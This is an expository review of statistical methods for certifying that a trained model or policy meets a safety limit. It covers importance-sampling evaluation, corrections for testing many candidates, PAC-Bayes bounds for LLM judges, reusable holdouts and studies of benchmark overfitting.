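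The reuse did no visible harm in the experiments. Daedalus2 wrongly accepted a policy in under 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car, for every type of bound, and never did so in a small grid world or in the advertising problem. This is good evidence for those three problems, though the advertising results average only 10 runs. It is weaker evidence for a long series of rounds in which most candidates are close to the baseline, because only an unsafe candidate can be wrongly accepted, and a search that starts from a mediocre policy probably produces few of them.

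### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

The diabetes experiment in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* uses importance weights in an easier setting. People with type 1 diabetes often use a formula to decide how much insulin to inject before a meal:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR.

CF and CR are settings that a doctor has to estimate for each patient. If CR is too small, the doses are too large and blood sugar can fall dangerously low. Thomas and colleagues worked with one simulated adult in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials.

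The old policy drew both settings at random each day from a range that a doctor might propose. The algorithm could switch to any of 27 preset alternatives, each drawing from a quarter of that range. It had to avoid, with 95% confidence, any change that would increase low blood sugar. It tested all 27 on the same records, using Student's t and a smaller error probability for each test. Unlike the Mountain Car experiments, it also allowed for uncertainty about the old policy's own performance.

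In 200 trials at each amount of data, the algorithm never made an unsafe change. It sometimes found an improvement with one month of data and always found one with five months. A version without the safety constraint often increased low blood sugar when data were scarce, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. In another 32 trials, the constraint was on high blood sugar, and every alternative either violated it or performed worse overall. The algorithm returned No Solution Found in all 32.

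If the true failure rate were above about 1.5%, 200 trials without a failure would be unlikely. But this result does not show that importance weights can handle long sequences of decisions. Each policy made one random choice per day, so each weight was a single ratio rather than a product. In effect, the algorithm evaluated each alternative on the quarter of days when the old policy drew settings that the alternative allowed. Thomas and colleagues also reduced the noise with predictions from a similar simulated patient. Without these predictions, unsafe changes were more frequent, though their rate was still well below 5%.

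### When the worse policy looks better

An estimator that is right on average can still rank two policies wrongly most of the time. *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) calls a selection method unfair if it picks the worse of two policies more often than the better one.

One of their examples is a chain of ten positions. Moving right earns nothing until the end of the chain, where each further move right earns 10. Moving left earns 1 and returns the player to the start. The old policy chooses left or right by coin toss at each of 200 steps. One new policy goes right 99% of the time and earns far more than the other, which goes left 99% of the time. The importance weights of the two new policies have the same distribution, so neither policy is further from the old one. Yet with 1,000 records, importance sampling gave the worse policy the higher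 estimate about 60% of the time, and weighted importance sampling did so about 95% of the time. The old policy rarely stays at the end of the chain, so its records seldom include the large rewards that the better policy would earn there.

Importance sampling can also favour policies suited to short records. A long record's weight is the product of more ratios, most of which may be below 1, so it is typically tiny. In an example where half the records had 2 steps and half had 80, the better policy was worth about 40 and the worse one about 1.4, but their median estimates were 0.01 and 0.98 respectively. Doroudi and colleagues worry about this problem in educational games and dialogue systems, where a bad policy produces short records by driving users away.

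These errors don't invalidate a safety test, because the test compares a candidate with a baseline, not with other candidates. But they can make the search pick the wrong candidate, and *High Confidence Policy Improvement* uses weighted importance sampling in its search. It may then return No Solution Found, or an acceptable policy when a much better one was available.

Doroudi and colleagues prove that selection is fair when the largest possible weights are small relative to the number of records and the true difference between the policies. This condition is hard to meet because the largest weight can grow exponentially with the length of a record. In one 50-step example, importance sampling would need more than 10¹⁴ records to be fair. They also propose a practical estimator that handles records of each length separately. It corrected most of the bias towards short records in their simulations,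 but it has no guarantee.

### What newer intervals can do

Several methods reduce the noise by adding a model of the returns. For a single decision, a *doubly robust* estimate is

predicted return of the new policy + w × (observed return − predicted return).

The weight now multiplies only the model's error. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) builds bounds from such estimates and stresses that the model need not be correct. A good model narrows the bounds, but they are valid because the old policy's action probabilities are known. The bounds are also *anytime-valid*, which means they hold at all sample sizes at once, so an analyst can check them after every new record and stop at any point.

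Known probabilities also help when an evaluator samples some groups more heavily than their share of the population of interest, as in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026). Reweighting the observations gives a direct bound for the whole population, so the evaluator doesn't have to divide delta among separate bounds for each group. The direct bound can be much more efficient, but the weights become large again if the evaluator rarely samples an important group.

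For long sequences, the most promising approach is to assume that the current situation contains everything that matters for what happens next. An estimator can then weight individual situations and actions instead of whole histories. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that, under this assumption, the best achievable variance grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of steps. But these estimators have to learn parts of the problem from data, and they reach that variance only if they learn those parts accurately enough.

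*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) supplements the real records with synthetic ones generated by a learned model, and uses the real records to correct the model's bias. Its intervals contained the true value at the intended rate in tests that included simulated sepsis treatment and real hospital records. Its guarantees are weaker than the truncated bound's because they hold either in the limit of infinite data or up to a small error.

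Many standard intervals are hard to use with repeated improvement. According to *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026), some common methods require the policy that collects the data to stay fixed, so they can't be used with Daedalus after it first changes its policy. Others allow that policy to adapt, but no standard method covers a new policy that would keep learning from its history once deployed.

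Even a valid, narrow interval describes only an average. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) points out that these methods ignore how much individual outcomes vary. A dosing policy could pass because it helps most patients a little, even if a few do much worse than before.

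## Correcting for every candidate that was considered

In the diabetes experiment, the algorithm tested all 27 alternative dosing policies on the same records, so nobody had to guess beforehand which one would pass. Testing them all required a wider margin for each. The same approach suits a team that can easily list its candidates but can't tell which are safe, for example when a finished chatbot can run with any of 100 settings of a safety filter.

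### What a longer list costs

Suppose a team fixes k models and then draws n test prompts. For any one model, the chance that the true average cost exceeds the sample mean by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). By the union bound, the chance that this happens to at least one of the k models is at most k times as large. Setting k × e^(−2nε²) equal to delta and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for all k models at once, with probability at least 1 − delta:

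true average cost ≤ sample mean + √( ln(k/delta) / (2n) ).

The only change from Hoeffding's bound for a single model is the k inside the logarithm. Because the bound holds for every model on the list, it also holds for whichever one the team picks, even if the team uses the same prompts to pick it.

The logarithm keeps long lists affordable. With 5,000 prompts and delta = 0.05, the margins are:

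| Models on the list | Margin (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 |
| 100 | 2.76 |
| 10,000 | 3.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.10 |

The alternative is to choose one of the 100 models on 2,000 prompts and test it on the other 3,000, which gives a margin of 2.23 points. This is smaller than the margin from testing all 100 models on all 5,000 prompts. With seven models or fewer, testing them all gives the smaller margin. If the team keeps s of its n prompts for the safety test, the two margins are equal when the number of models is k = (1/delta)^(n/s − 1). If the team keeps 1,000 of the 5,000 prompts for the test, the margins are equal at 160,000 models.

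A team that splits its data also risks sending the wrong model to the test, especially if 2,000 prompts are too few to tell the candidates apart. Testing every model avoids this risk and lets the team choose the most useful one that passes. Splitting is better when the candidate data clearly favour one model. It is also the natural choice when the team needs some of the prompts to train the models.

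The union bound also ignores any overlap between similar models, so 100 near-copies of one chatbot cost as much as 100 unrelated ones.

### Why counting fails for a whole network

In principle, the list could contain every network that training might return. The bound would then apply to the training data, so the team would not need to hold anything out. But a network with three billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, can take 2 to the power 4.8 × 10¹⁰ different forms, and the logarithm of that number is about 3.3 × 10¹⁰. With fewer than about 17 billion samples, the margin is above 100 points and the bound is useless even for a network that makes no mistakes. A margin of 2.23 points would require about 33 trillion samples.

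Researchers call a bound *vacuous* if it is no better than what we already knew, such as an error rate of at most 100%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that a search over the wording of a prompt can also produce a vacuous bound, even if the model never changes. There are 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000. With 500 test cases, the margin needed to cover all of them is 107 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous.

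*Uniform convergence* bounds hold for every model in a class at once. The union bound is the simplest. More refined bounds replace the number of models with a measure of how differently they can behave on the sample. For example, a filter threshold can take infinitely many values, but it can divide 1,000 scored responses into shown and withheld in at most 1,001 ways. The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number of examples that its models can label in every possible way. *Rademacher complexity* measures how closely the best model in the class can match random labels.

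These measures work well for simple rules, but for large networks they usually give vacuous bounds too. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels, and the networks matched every label, which is the worst possible result on a measure of this kind.

### Charging each model according to a prior

The union bound allows each model an equal share of the error probability, delta/k. The shares can also be unequal. Before seeing the data, the team gives each model h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and allows that model an error probability of delta × P(h). The total is still at most delta, and the margin for model h becomes

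√( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/delta)) / (2n) ).

If every weight is 1/k, this is the earlier formula. The weights are called a *prior*, but the bound holds even if they don't reflect anyone's beliefs. A poor prior only makes the margin wider.

*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend this idea to algorithms that return a probability distribution over models and draw one at random. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far that distribution is from the prior. If the distribution puts all its probability on a single model h, the divergence equals ln(1/P(h)).

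The usual prior for language models gives more weight to models with shorter descriptions. A model that takes C bits to describe gets a weight of roughly 2 to the power −C, which adds about 0.69 × C to the numerator. If training starts from a fixed base model, C only has to cover the change from that model.

The first successes concerned next-word prediction. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) obtained useful bounds for pretrained models with up to nearly a billion parameters, but the models were compressed so severely that those with the best bounds wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counted tokens instead of documents as data points, which made the sample far larger. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2, compressed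 to 2 bits per parameter, the paper showed that the model's first guess at the next token is wrong at most 58.3% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing.

That figure is an average over passages already in the data set, with only the next token drawn afresh, so it doesn't cover new passages. It also isn't a bound on harmful behaviour. It was worse than the 47.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model because the larger model takes more bits to describe. *Requential Coding* (2026) reports a compression method whose bounds on prediction loss improve as models grow.

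*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds a quantity closer to safety, the error rate of fine-tuned *judges*, which are models that label a chatbot's responses as safe or unsafe. The bound applies to one fixed chatbot's responses to prompts from one fixed distribution.

LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a relatively small set of added parameters, gave vacuous bounds in every case. Its shortest descriptions on the largest data set took about 800,000 bits, so the formula above gives a margin of about 96 points even with 300,567 examples. LoRA-GT, the method that worked best, trains as few as one number per layer and rounds it coarsely. For a judge with 32 layers and eight billion parameters, the whole change can fit in 80 bits.

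For a smaller judge, with one billion parameters, the results were:

| Data set | Examples | Error on test data | Upper bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 20.4% | 39.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 16.4% | 29.7% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 28.7% | 31.6% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 21.3% | 22.6% |

The last bound is tight, but the judge it describes is wrong about a fifth of the time. Lamb and colleagues also found that, on the two smallest data sets, holding out about a tenth of the examples already gave a tighter bound than their method did. For Egida, that is only about 80 examples. Their method is most attractive when a team can't spare even that many. It can also show which kinds of fine-tuning generalise reliably, whereas a held-out bound depends only on the measured error and the sample size.

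*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds the average accuracy on new tasks of a four-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning. An automatic checker rewarded the model for correct answers in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The database task involves a sequence of decisions, since the model can try queries for up to five turns before it answers. According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier bounds for reinforcement learning were limited to small networks in simulation.

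The bound depends on the final model and not on how training found it, so Zhu and colleagues could first train a large set of added parameters without restriction. They then trained a second version to imitate the first with only 3,984 adjustable numbers, and rounded each number to one of five levels. The compressed model kept 84% to 97% of the first version's accuracy. The lower bounds on its accuracy were 6 to 11 points below the measured values and 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy. The bounds hold only for new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks.

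These bounds used between 438,908 and 2.5 million training problems. By Hoeffding's formula, a test on 4,096 fresh problems would have a margin of 1.9 points. The paper's own analysis confirms that a bound from independent test data has no penalty for the model's complexity. So a developer deciding whether to deploy a model will usually do better with a held-out test if a few thousand fresh test cases are available. The compression bounds are more valuable as evidence that training has found something general.

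### A test for each setting

Many practical choices involve a short list of settings for a model that has already been trained. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, treat such a choice as a set of hypothesis tests. For each setting, the hypothesis to reject is that its true average cost is above the limit. A *p-value* measures the evidence against this hypothesis. If the setting really is unsafe, its p-value is at most u with probability at most u, for any u between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid p-value:

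p = e^(−2n(limit − sample mean)²),

or 1 if the sample mean is above the limit. The p-value is at most delta exactly when Hoeffding's upper confidence bound is within the limit, so for a single setting this is the same safety test as before.

Suppose a chatbot has a filter that withholds a response if its harm score is above a threshold. A withheld response has a cost of 0. Higher thresholds withhold less, which makes the chatbot more useful but lets more harm through. The team trained both the chatbot and the filter on other data. It tests five thresholds on 3,000 prompts, with a limit of 5% and delta = 0.05:

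| Threshold | Harmful responses shown | p-value | Passes at 0.01 | Passes at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 | 0.00002 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.2 | 40 | 0.0003 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.3 | 58 | 0.004 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.4 | 75 | 0.024 | No | Yes |
| 0.5 | 96 | 0.14 | No | No |

Under the *Bonferroni correction*, which is the union bound applied to p-values, a setting passes if its p-value is at most delta/k. Here delta/k is 0.01, so the first three thresholds pass. With probability at least 95%, no unsafe setting passes. The team can then choose among the passing settings by any method, including comparing their usefulness on the same 3,000 prompts. It would probably choose 0.3, which withholds the least.

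The guarantee limits the chance of even one false pass. Conformal risk control, a related method, limits the expected loss of the chosen setting, averaged over possible samples. Some earlier methods required the loss to only rise or only fall as a single setting increased. The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues doesn't require this, so it can handle several settings at once, or a loss that goes up and down.

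### Why an order fixed in advance costs nothing

*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids dividing delta by five. Before looking at the test data, the team orders the thresholds from most to least likely to be safe. It then tests each at the full 0.05 and stops at the first failure. In the example, the four thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4 pass and 0.5 fails, so the team can use 0.4, which the Bonferroni correction rejected.

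It may seem odd that five tests at 5% each carry a total risk of only 5%. The proof depends on the first unsafe setting in the order:

1. The order and the true average costs don't depend on the test data, so the first unsafe setting is the same one whatever data the team draws.
2. Testing stops at the first failure. The procedure can therefore pass an unsafe setting only if it passes this one.
3. This one passes with probability at most delta.

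If no setting is unsafe, a false pass is impossible. The argument doesn't depend on the length of the list, so it also holds for 500 thresholds.

The stopping rule is essential because if the team carried on after a failure, a later unsafe setting would get its own chance to pass by luck. The team must also choose the order without using the test data. If it sorted the settings by p-value, smallest first, and tested them in that order, it would pass every setting with a p-value of at most 0.05, just as it would with no correction.

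A bad order doesn't break the guarantee, but it can stop the procedure before it reaches a setting that would pass. If the team had started at 0.5, it would have stopped immediately and returned No Solution Found, although four of the other thresholds could have passed. When nobody knows where the safe settings are, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting at several places in the list and dividing delta by the number of starting points. Another option is to learn a good order from a separate part of the data.

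*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) is a monograph built around Learn then Test. It also covers a less strict standard, the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of unsafe settings among those that pass. This standard lets more settings through, but it is risky for someone who will deploy only one. If 20 settings pass every time and one of them is always unsafe, the false discovery rate is 5%. But a team that always picks the most useful setting could pick the unsafe one every time, since the most useful settings are often borderline on safety.

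One of their experiments compares Learn then Test with simply choosing the setting with the lowest measured error. The task was to classify pictures of clothing, with 12 settings, an error limit of 20% and delta = 0.2. They report that the simple method exceeded the limit in 53% of runs and Learn then Test in 3%.

These figures are hard to explain. In this experiment, Learn then Test used the Bonferroni correction and then chose the passing setting with the lowest measured error. The setting with the lowest error also has the smallest p-value, so the two methods should make the same choice unless Learn then Test returns nothing. But in the one run that Farzaneh and Simeone show in detail, the best setting had an error of 16.1% on 10,000 examples and passed easily. The theory behind the method doesn't depend on this experiment, but the experiment is poor evidence of how much the method helps.

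### How much multiple testing recovers

A safety test has high *power* if it usually passes policies that are acceptable. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* chose its single candidate on a fifth of the data, so an unlucky choice could waste the other four fifths. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, tried to recover some of that power for policies that treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff, such as one that shows an advertisement to people who seem likely to respond.

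Their method also uses a fifth of the data to choose cutoffs, but it can test several. It begins with the cutoff that seems most likely to pass, then adds cutoffs with larger estimated gains as long as the whole group still seems likely to pass after the correction. If several pass, it uses all the data to pick the one with the largest estimated gain.

CSPI-MT's correction is milder than Bonferroni's because it accounts for the correlation between estimates. Two cutoffs lead to different decisions only for people whose scores fall between them, so estimates for neighbouring cutoffs tend to be too high or too low together. For a single normally distributed estimate and a 5% error probability, the lower bound is 1.64 standard errors below the estimate. Bonferroni's correction for five cutoffs raises this to 2.33. CSPI-MT calculates the number of standard errors by simulating estimates with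 the same correlations as the real ones. For closely related cutoffs, the result can be much nearer to 1.64.

Cho and colleagues compared CSPI-MT with two adapted versions of the older algorithm, one using a t-test and the other a Hoeffding bound, on artificial data and on data from a French experiment in job counselling. At an error probability of 5%, CSPI-MT passed a policy more than twice as often as the t-test version on two artificial problems, and about 50% more often on the French data. The Hoeffding version never found an improvement, although at least half the cutoffs were better than the baseline. The comparison with the Hoeffding version is unfair to the original algorithm, which used the truncated bound.

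Cho and colleagues also tried a version of their method that tests only one cutoff, and it showed the same large improvements over the t-test version, so much of the gain did not come from testing several cutoffs. Both versions use doubly robust estimates, which are less noisy than importance weighting alone. Testing several cutoffs helped most when the score was only weakly related to the benefit and many people didn't respond to the treatment.

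The guarantee is exact only in the limit of infinite data, so the error rate needs checking at realistic sample sizes. Cho and colleagues checked it on a problem where treating nobody was the best policy, so any change was a mistake. Picking the cutoff with the largest estimated gain made a mistake more than 80% of the time, while CSPI-MT kept the error rate within the specified limit. The paper gives the sample size as 12,000 in one place and 2,000 in another, so it is unclear whether the result was shown for a sample as small as 2,000.

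### The list must not depend on the test data

All these corrections require a list of candidates chosen without using the test data. Suppose the team in the filter example sees that 0.4 passes and 0.5 fails, and decides to try 0.45. With different data it might have tried 0.35 or nothing, so counting six thresholds instead of five does not restore the guarantee. The team could have avoided this problem by listing 100 closely spaced thresholds at the start. If it had tested them in a fixed sequence, the extra thresholds would not have widened the margin.

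The mistake is easier to miss when the candidates are trained models. A team that trains on 5,000 prompts and saves 100 checkpoints can't set k to 100 and apply the bound to the same prompts, because different prompts would have produced different checkpoints and k has to count every model that could have appeared. If the team had trained the checkpoints on separate data, k would be 100. CSPI-MT keeps the data separate by choosing its cutoffs on one part and testing them on the rest.

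PAC-Bayes bounds allow training and testing on the same data, because the prior gives a weight to every model that training could return. But neither the prior nor the base model from which the description starts can depend on those data. This is hard to verify for a public benchmark, because the base model's developer may have trained it on the same examples without saying so.

A team that can't list its candidates in advance needs either fresh data or a correction based on stability, meaning a limit on how much any single data point can affect what the team tries next.

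## Reusing the same data while limiting its influence on the choice

Suppose a team wants to ask 100 questions of its data, each suggested by the answer to the last. If it uses fresh data every time, 5,000 prompts allow only 50 per question, and Hoeffding's margin is 17 points. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, pointed out that needing so much data leads people to reuse their test data anyway, and they showed how to do so safely. The bound fails when the same data are used to choose what to test, because the choice can depend on chance features of the sample. If replacing any single data point would barely change the choice, the choice can't depend closely on those features, and the team can choose and test on the same data.

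### What stability means

An algorithm is *ε-stable* if replacing any one data point changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Here ε measures stability, not the margin. With ε = 0.01, an algorithm that picks a certain model 20% of the time would pick it at most 20.2% of the time after the replacement. The data is held fixed, so these probabilities come only from the algorithm's own random draws.

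A rule that uses the data to choose a model must be randomized to be ε-stable. The rule "pick the model with the lowest measured cost" is not ε-stable for any ε, because when two models are nearly tied, changing one prompt can move the probability of picking the first from 0 to 1. Adding random noise to the measured costs before comparing them makes the rule stable.

This definition is known as *differential privacy*. Computer scientists devised it so that an organisation could publish statistics about a group of people while revealing almost nothing about any one of them. It has two properties that older definitions of stability lack. Anything computed from a stable output, without going back to the data, is also stable. A series of stable steps is also stable as a whole, even if each step depends on the results of earlier ones, and its ε is at most the sum of the ε values of the steps.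 The proof therefore doesn't need to describe how a human analyst thinks, as long as the analyst sees the data only through stable answers.

### Why the bound stays nearly valid

Suppose that for every fixed policy, the bound fails with probability at most β over the random draw of the sample. The aim is to limit the probability that the bound fails for the policy a stable algorithm chooses.

1. Let y be the chosen policy. By Bayes' rule, Pr(sample | y chosen) / Pr(sample) = Pr(y chosen | sample) / Pr(y chosen). Misleading samples are therefore over-represented among the cases where the algorithm chooses y only to the extent that they make it more likely to choose y.
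2. Replacing one data point changes the probability of choosing y by a factor of at most e^ε. Replacing all n points turns any sample into any other, so the ratio in step 1 is never more than e^(nε).
3. The ratio is usually much smaller, because the effects of n independent points partly cancel. Except with a small probability r, it is at most F = exp( nε²/2 + ε√(n ln(2/r)/2) ).
4. The chance that the bound fails for the chosen policy is therefore at most F × β + r. To keep this within delta, the team computes the bound with an error probability of β = (delta − r)/F.

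The correction is mild if ε is small compared with 1/√n. With 5,000 prompts, delta = 0.05 and ε = 0.0014, the best choice of r gives β of about 0.040. Hoeffding's margin is then 1.79 points, compared with 1.73 points for a model fixed in advance. Raising ε to 0.014 increases the margin to 2.31 points.

But the noise also makes the choice less accurate. A standard way to keep the choice stable is to add noise with an average size of 2/(nε) to each measured harm rate, then pick the model with the lowest result. That is 2.8 points for ε = 0.014 and 28 points for ε = 0.0014, which would hide most differences between chatbots. If the team instead chose on 2,000 prompts and tested on 3,000, its margin would be 2.23 points, and the harm rates it used to choose would have a standard error of only about half a point if they were near 5%. For a single choice of this kind, splitting the data gives a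 smaller margin and a more accurate choice.

Stability is more useful when the team consults the data many times. Using fresh data for each of m questions requires a sample size proportional to m. Dwork and colleagues showed that if the team reuses the same data and adds independent noise to each answer, the sample size needed for a fixed accuracy grows roughly as the square root of m.

### The reusable holdout

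Dwork and colleagues built a practical tool on this idea in 2015. The analyst may do anything with the training data but can reach the held-out data only through an algorithm called *Thresholdout*. For each quantity the analyst asks about, such as a classifier's accuracy, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It computes the average on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. It compares the difference between them with a threshold, such as 0.04, to which it has added noise.
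3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training average. The analyst could have computed this number alone, and so learns only that the two averages roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the held-out average plus noise and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget reaches zero, it gives no more answers.

Most of the protection comes from the third step. An analyst whose ideas usually prove correct on the held-out data learns very little about those data, so the analyst can ask a number of questions that is exponential in the sample size. Only answers that report overfitting count against the budget.

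Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on their data with no signal, where reusing an ordinary held-out set had made a useless classifier look more than 63% accurate. The analyst's classifier now showed essentially no overfitting to the held-out data, and the reported accuracy was valid to within about the threshold of 0.04. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier despite the noise that Thresholdout adds.

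The experiment used less noise than the proof requires, and noise of a different kind. This matters because the proven guarantee needs very large samples. Answering 100 questions to within 5 percentage points, with a 5% chance of error and a budget of ten, requires about 55 million held-out examples under the theorem. If the analyst had listed the same questions in advance, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound would require about 1,700. Dwork and colleagues say that the constants in their proof are not meant for direct use. Thresholdout is a sensible precaution with good experimental support, but a team with a few thousand examples can't cite its theorem as a guarantee.

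### Revealing only pass or fail

In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) proposed telling the analyst only whether each hypothesis passed on the held-out data. A safety test can work this way because its hypothesis is that a candidate is within the limit, and it doesn't need to report a score.

Suppose a team tests candidates on the same held-out data and stops at the first pass. Every result before that is "fail", so the team could in principle have worked out beforehand what it would try after one failure, after two, and so on. The list of candidates therefore doesn't depend on the held-out data. If the team allows itself s attempts and each test has an error probability of p, the union bound limits the chance of a false pass to s × p.

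A team can revise a candidate that failed its safety test and validly test it again on the same data. The team has to fix the maximum number of attempts in advance and divide delta by that number. It also must not see by how much a candidate failed or read the responses that made it fail, which is hard for developers who want to know what to repair.

If the team continues after a pass, more sequences of answers are possible. With up to k passes, the limit becomes s^k × p, so 100 attempts with two passes need the same correction as a list of 10,000 models.

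Thresholdout uses up its budget on hypotheses that overfit the training data, whereas the Generic Holdout can reject an exponentially large number of them. The tradeoff is that the Generic Holdout doesn't estimate how good the accepted model is. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another small held-out set for that estimate.

### Choosing and testing policies on all the data

Cho and colleagues applied stability to the choice of a policy in *SNPL*, short for "safe noisy policy learning". The user lists a finite set of policies, names a goal to maximise and sets limits on other outcomes. The algorithm then uses the full data set twice:

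1. It takes the policies one at a time and computes a lower confidence bound on how far each outcome is inside its limit. The policy's score is the worst of these bounds.
2. It adds noise to the score and keeps the policy if the result is above a noisy threshold centred on zero. It stops once it has kept a set number of policies, which was ten in the experiments.
3. It computes joint lower bounds for the policies it kept, using the error probability corrected for stability. In the experiments this was about 8% instead of 10%.
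4. Among the policies whose bounds are all above zero, it returns the one with the highest estimated goal. If there are none, it keeps the baseline.

The main test was the text-message experiment, on 2,949 policies. It compared the method with three data splits that used 25%, 50% or 75% of the data for selection, and with a Bonferroni correction for all the policies.

With bounds valid at any sample size, Cho and colleagues report that SNPL's largest advantage in finding an acceptable policy was a 300% improvement over the best competitor, at 8,000 observations. At 12,000 observations, its average gain in the target outcome, user retention, was 150% higher than the best competitor's. With approximate bounds, the advantage was smaller. SNPL found an acceptable policy about 50% more often at 1,000 observations, but by 4,000 the Bonferroni method achieved a larger average gain in retention.

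The data were extremely noisy. Cho and colleagues measure the signal as a policy's distance from its limit divided by the standard error of the estimate, and with 13,000 observations this ratio was as low as 0.008 for some policies. In their test on artificial data with a stronger signal and 2,500 policies, SNPL found an acceptable policy in 20% of runs, compared with 54% for Bonferroni and 51% for the split that used a quarter of the data for selection.

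The noise SNPL adds suggests a simpler explanation for these results. Outcomes run from 0 to 1, so the true values of two policies can't differ by more than 1 on any outcome. The paper's formulas and stated settings imply that the noise added to each score at 12,000 observations has an average size of at least 29, so the first stage must have picked its ten policies almost at random. A nearly random choice was enough if many of the 2,949 policies were acceptable, because testing ten policies jointly requires a much smaller correction than testing all of them. Drawing ten policies at random before seeing the test data and then applying an ordinary Bonferroni correction should have worked about as well. A nearly random first stage would also explain the poor results on the artificial data, if good policies were rarer there.

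The guarantee doesn't depend on this explanation, but the experiment is weak evidence that stable selection finds good policies. Cho and colleagues also split the data in this experiment, using all but about 13,000 of the company's roughly 1.2 million observations to construct the list of policies. SNPL avoids a second split, but the list still can't depend on the data used for the test.

SNPL also applies only to single decisions. It assumes that the experimenters know how likely each person was to receive each treatment, and that this probability was always above some minimum. A randomised experiment meets these conditions, but ordinary business or hospital records often don't.

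### How much reuse inflates scores in practice

These methods guard against a worst case, and researchers have studied how close ordinary practice comes to it. In 2014 Dwork and colleagues cited competitions run by the company Kaggle, where scores on a reused test set were often clearly better than scores on a fresh one. But a later analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions found little evidence of severe overfitting.

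The best-known checks concern two image collections that researchers had reused for almost a decade. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. The results suggest that overfitting to the old tests did not cause the drop. Overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, since their designers had the most chances to adapt to those tests, but each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to more than one point gained on the new one. The 2019 paper attributes the drop to slightly harder images.

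Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much choosing a model on the test set inflates its score. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they trained 30 versions of a model with random settings, then compared the test score of the version that did best on validation data with that of the version that did best on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the average score by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.2 to 2.8 points on three language tasks with much less data. When they chose every model's settings on the test set, the top-ranked model never changed, and only two pairs of adjacent models swapped ranks.

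This is reassuring for someone comparing models, because a similar upward shift in every score doesn't change their order. But a safety test compares one model with a fixed limit, so a shift of a point or two can let an unsafe model pass. The experiment also didn't involve adaptive choices. The 30 settings were drawn at random, without using the test scores, so the union bound would already cover them. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a search guided by earlier results could overfit more.

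One explanation for why reuse has done so little harm, from Blum and Hardt in 2015, is that researchers react mainly to clear improvements on the previous best score. They then ignore most of the information in the other scores, much as if Thresholdout had withheld it. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews other explanations, including the finding that tests with many possible answers per question are harder to overfit.

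Blum and Hardt's explanation is weaker for language models, because developers often see separate scores for many tasks. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that with one overall score, the test set size needed to track the best model grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If users can weight the criteria as they like, and the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of that logarithm, the size needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions. For a million submissions, the natural logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000.

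They also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. The attacker took two models that tended to fail on different questions and submitted thousands of "routers", which randomly chose one of the two models for each question. The attacker then combined the routers that seemed to do well into a final router by majority vote. In one version, the leaderboard revealed a router's task scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. In the other, it revealed a router's overall score only if that score set a new record.

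| Average over four benchmarks | Task scores | Overall records |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between published and held-out score (90th percentile) | 8.4 points | 4.1 points |
| Final router came first on the reused test but not on held-out data | 95% of trials | 49% of trials |

The final router never ranked first on the held-out data. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, so they show what is possible, not what developers usually do. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes such errors.

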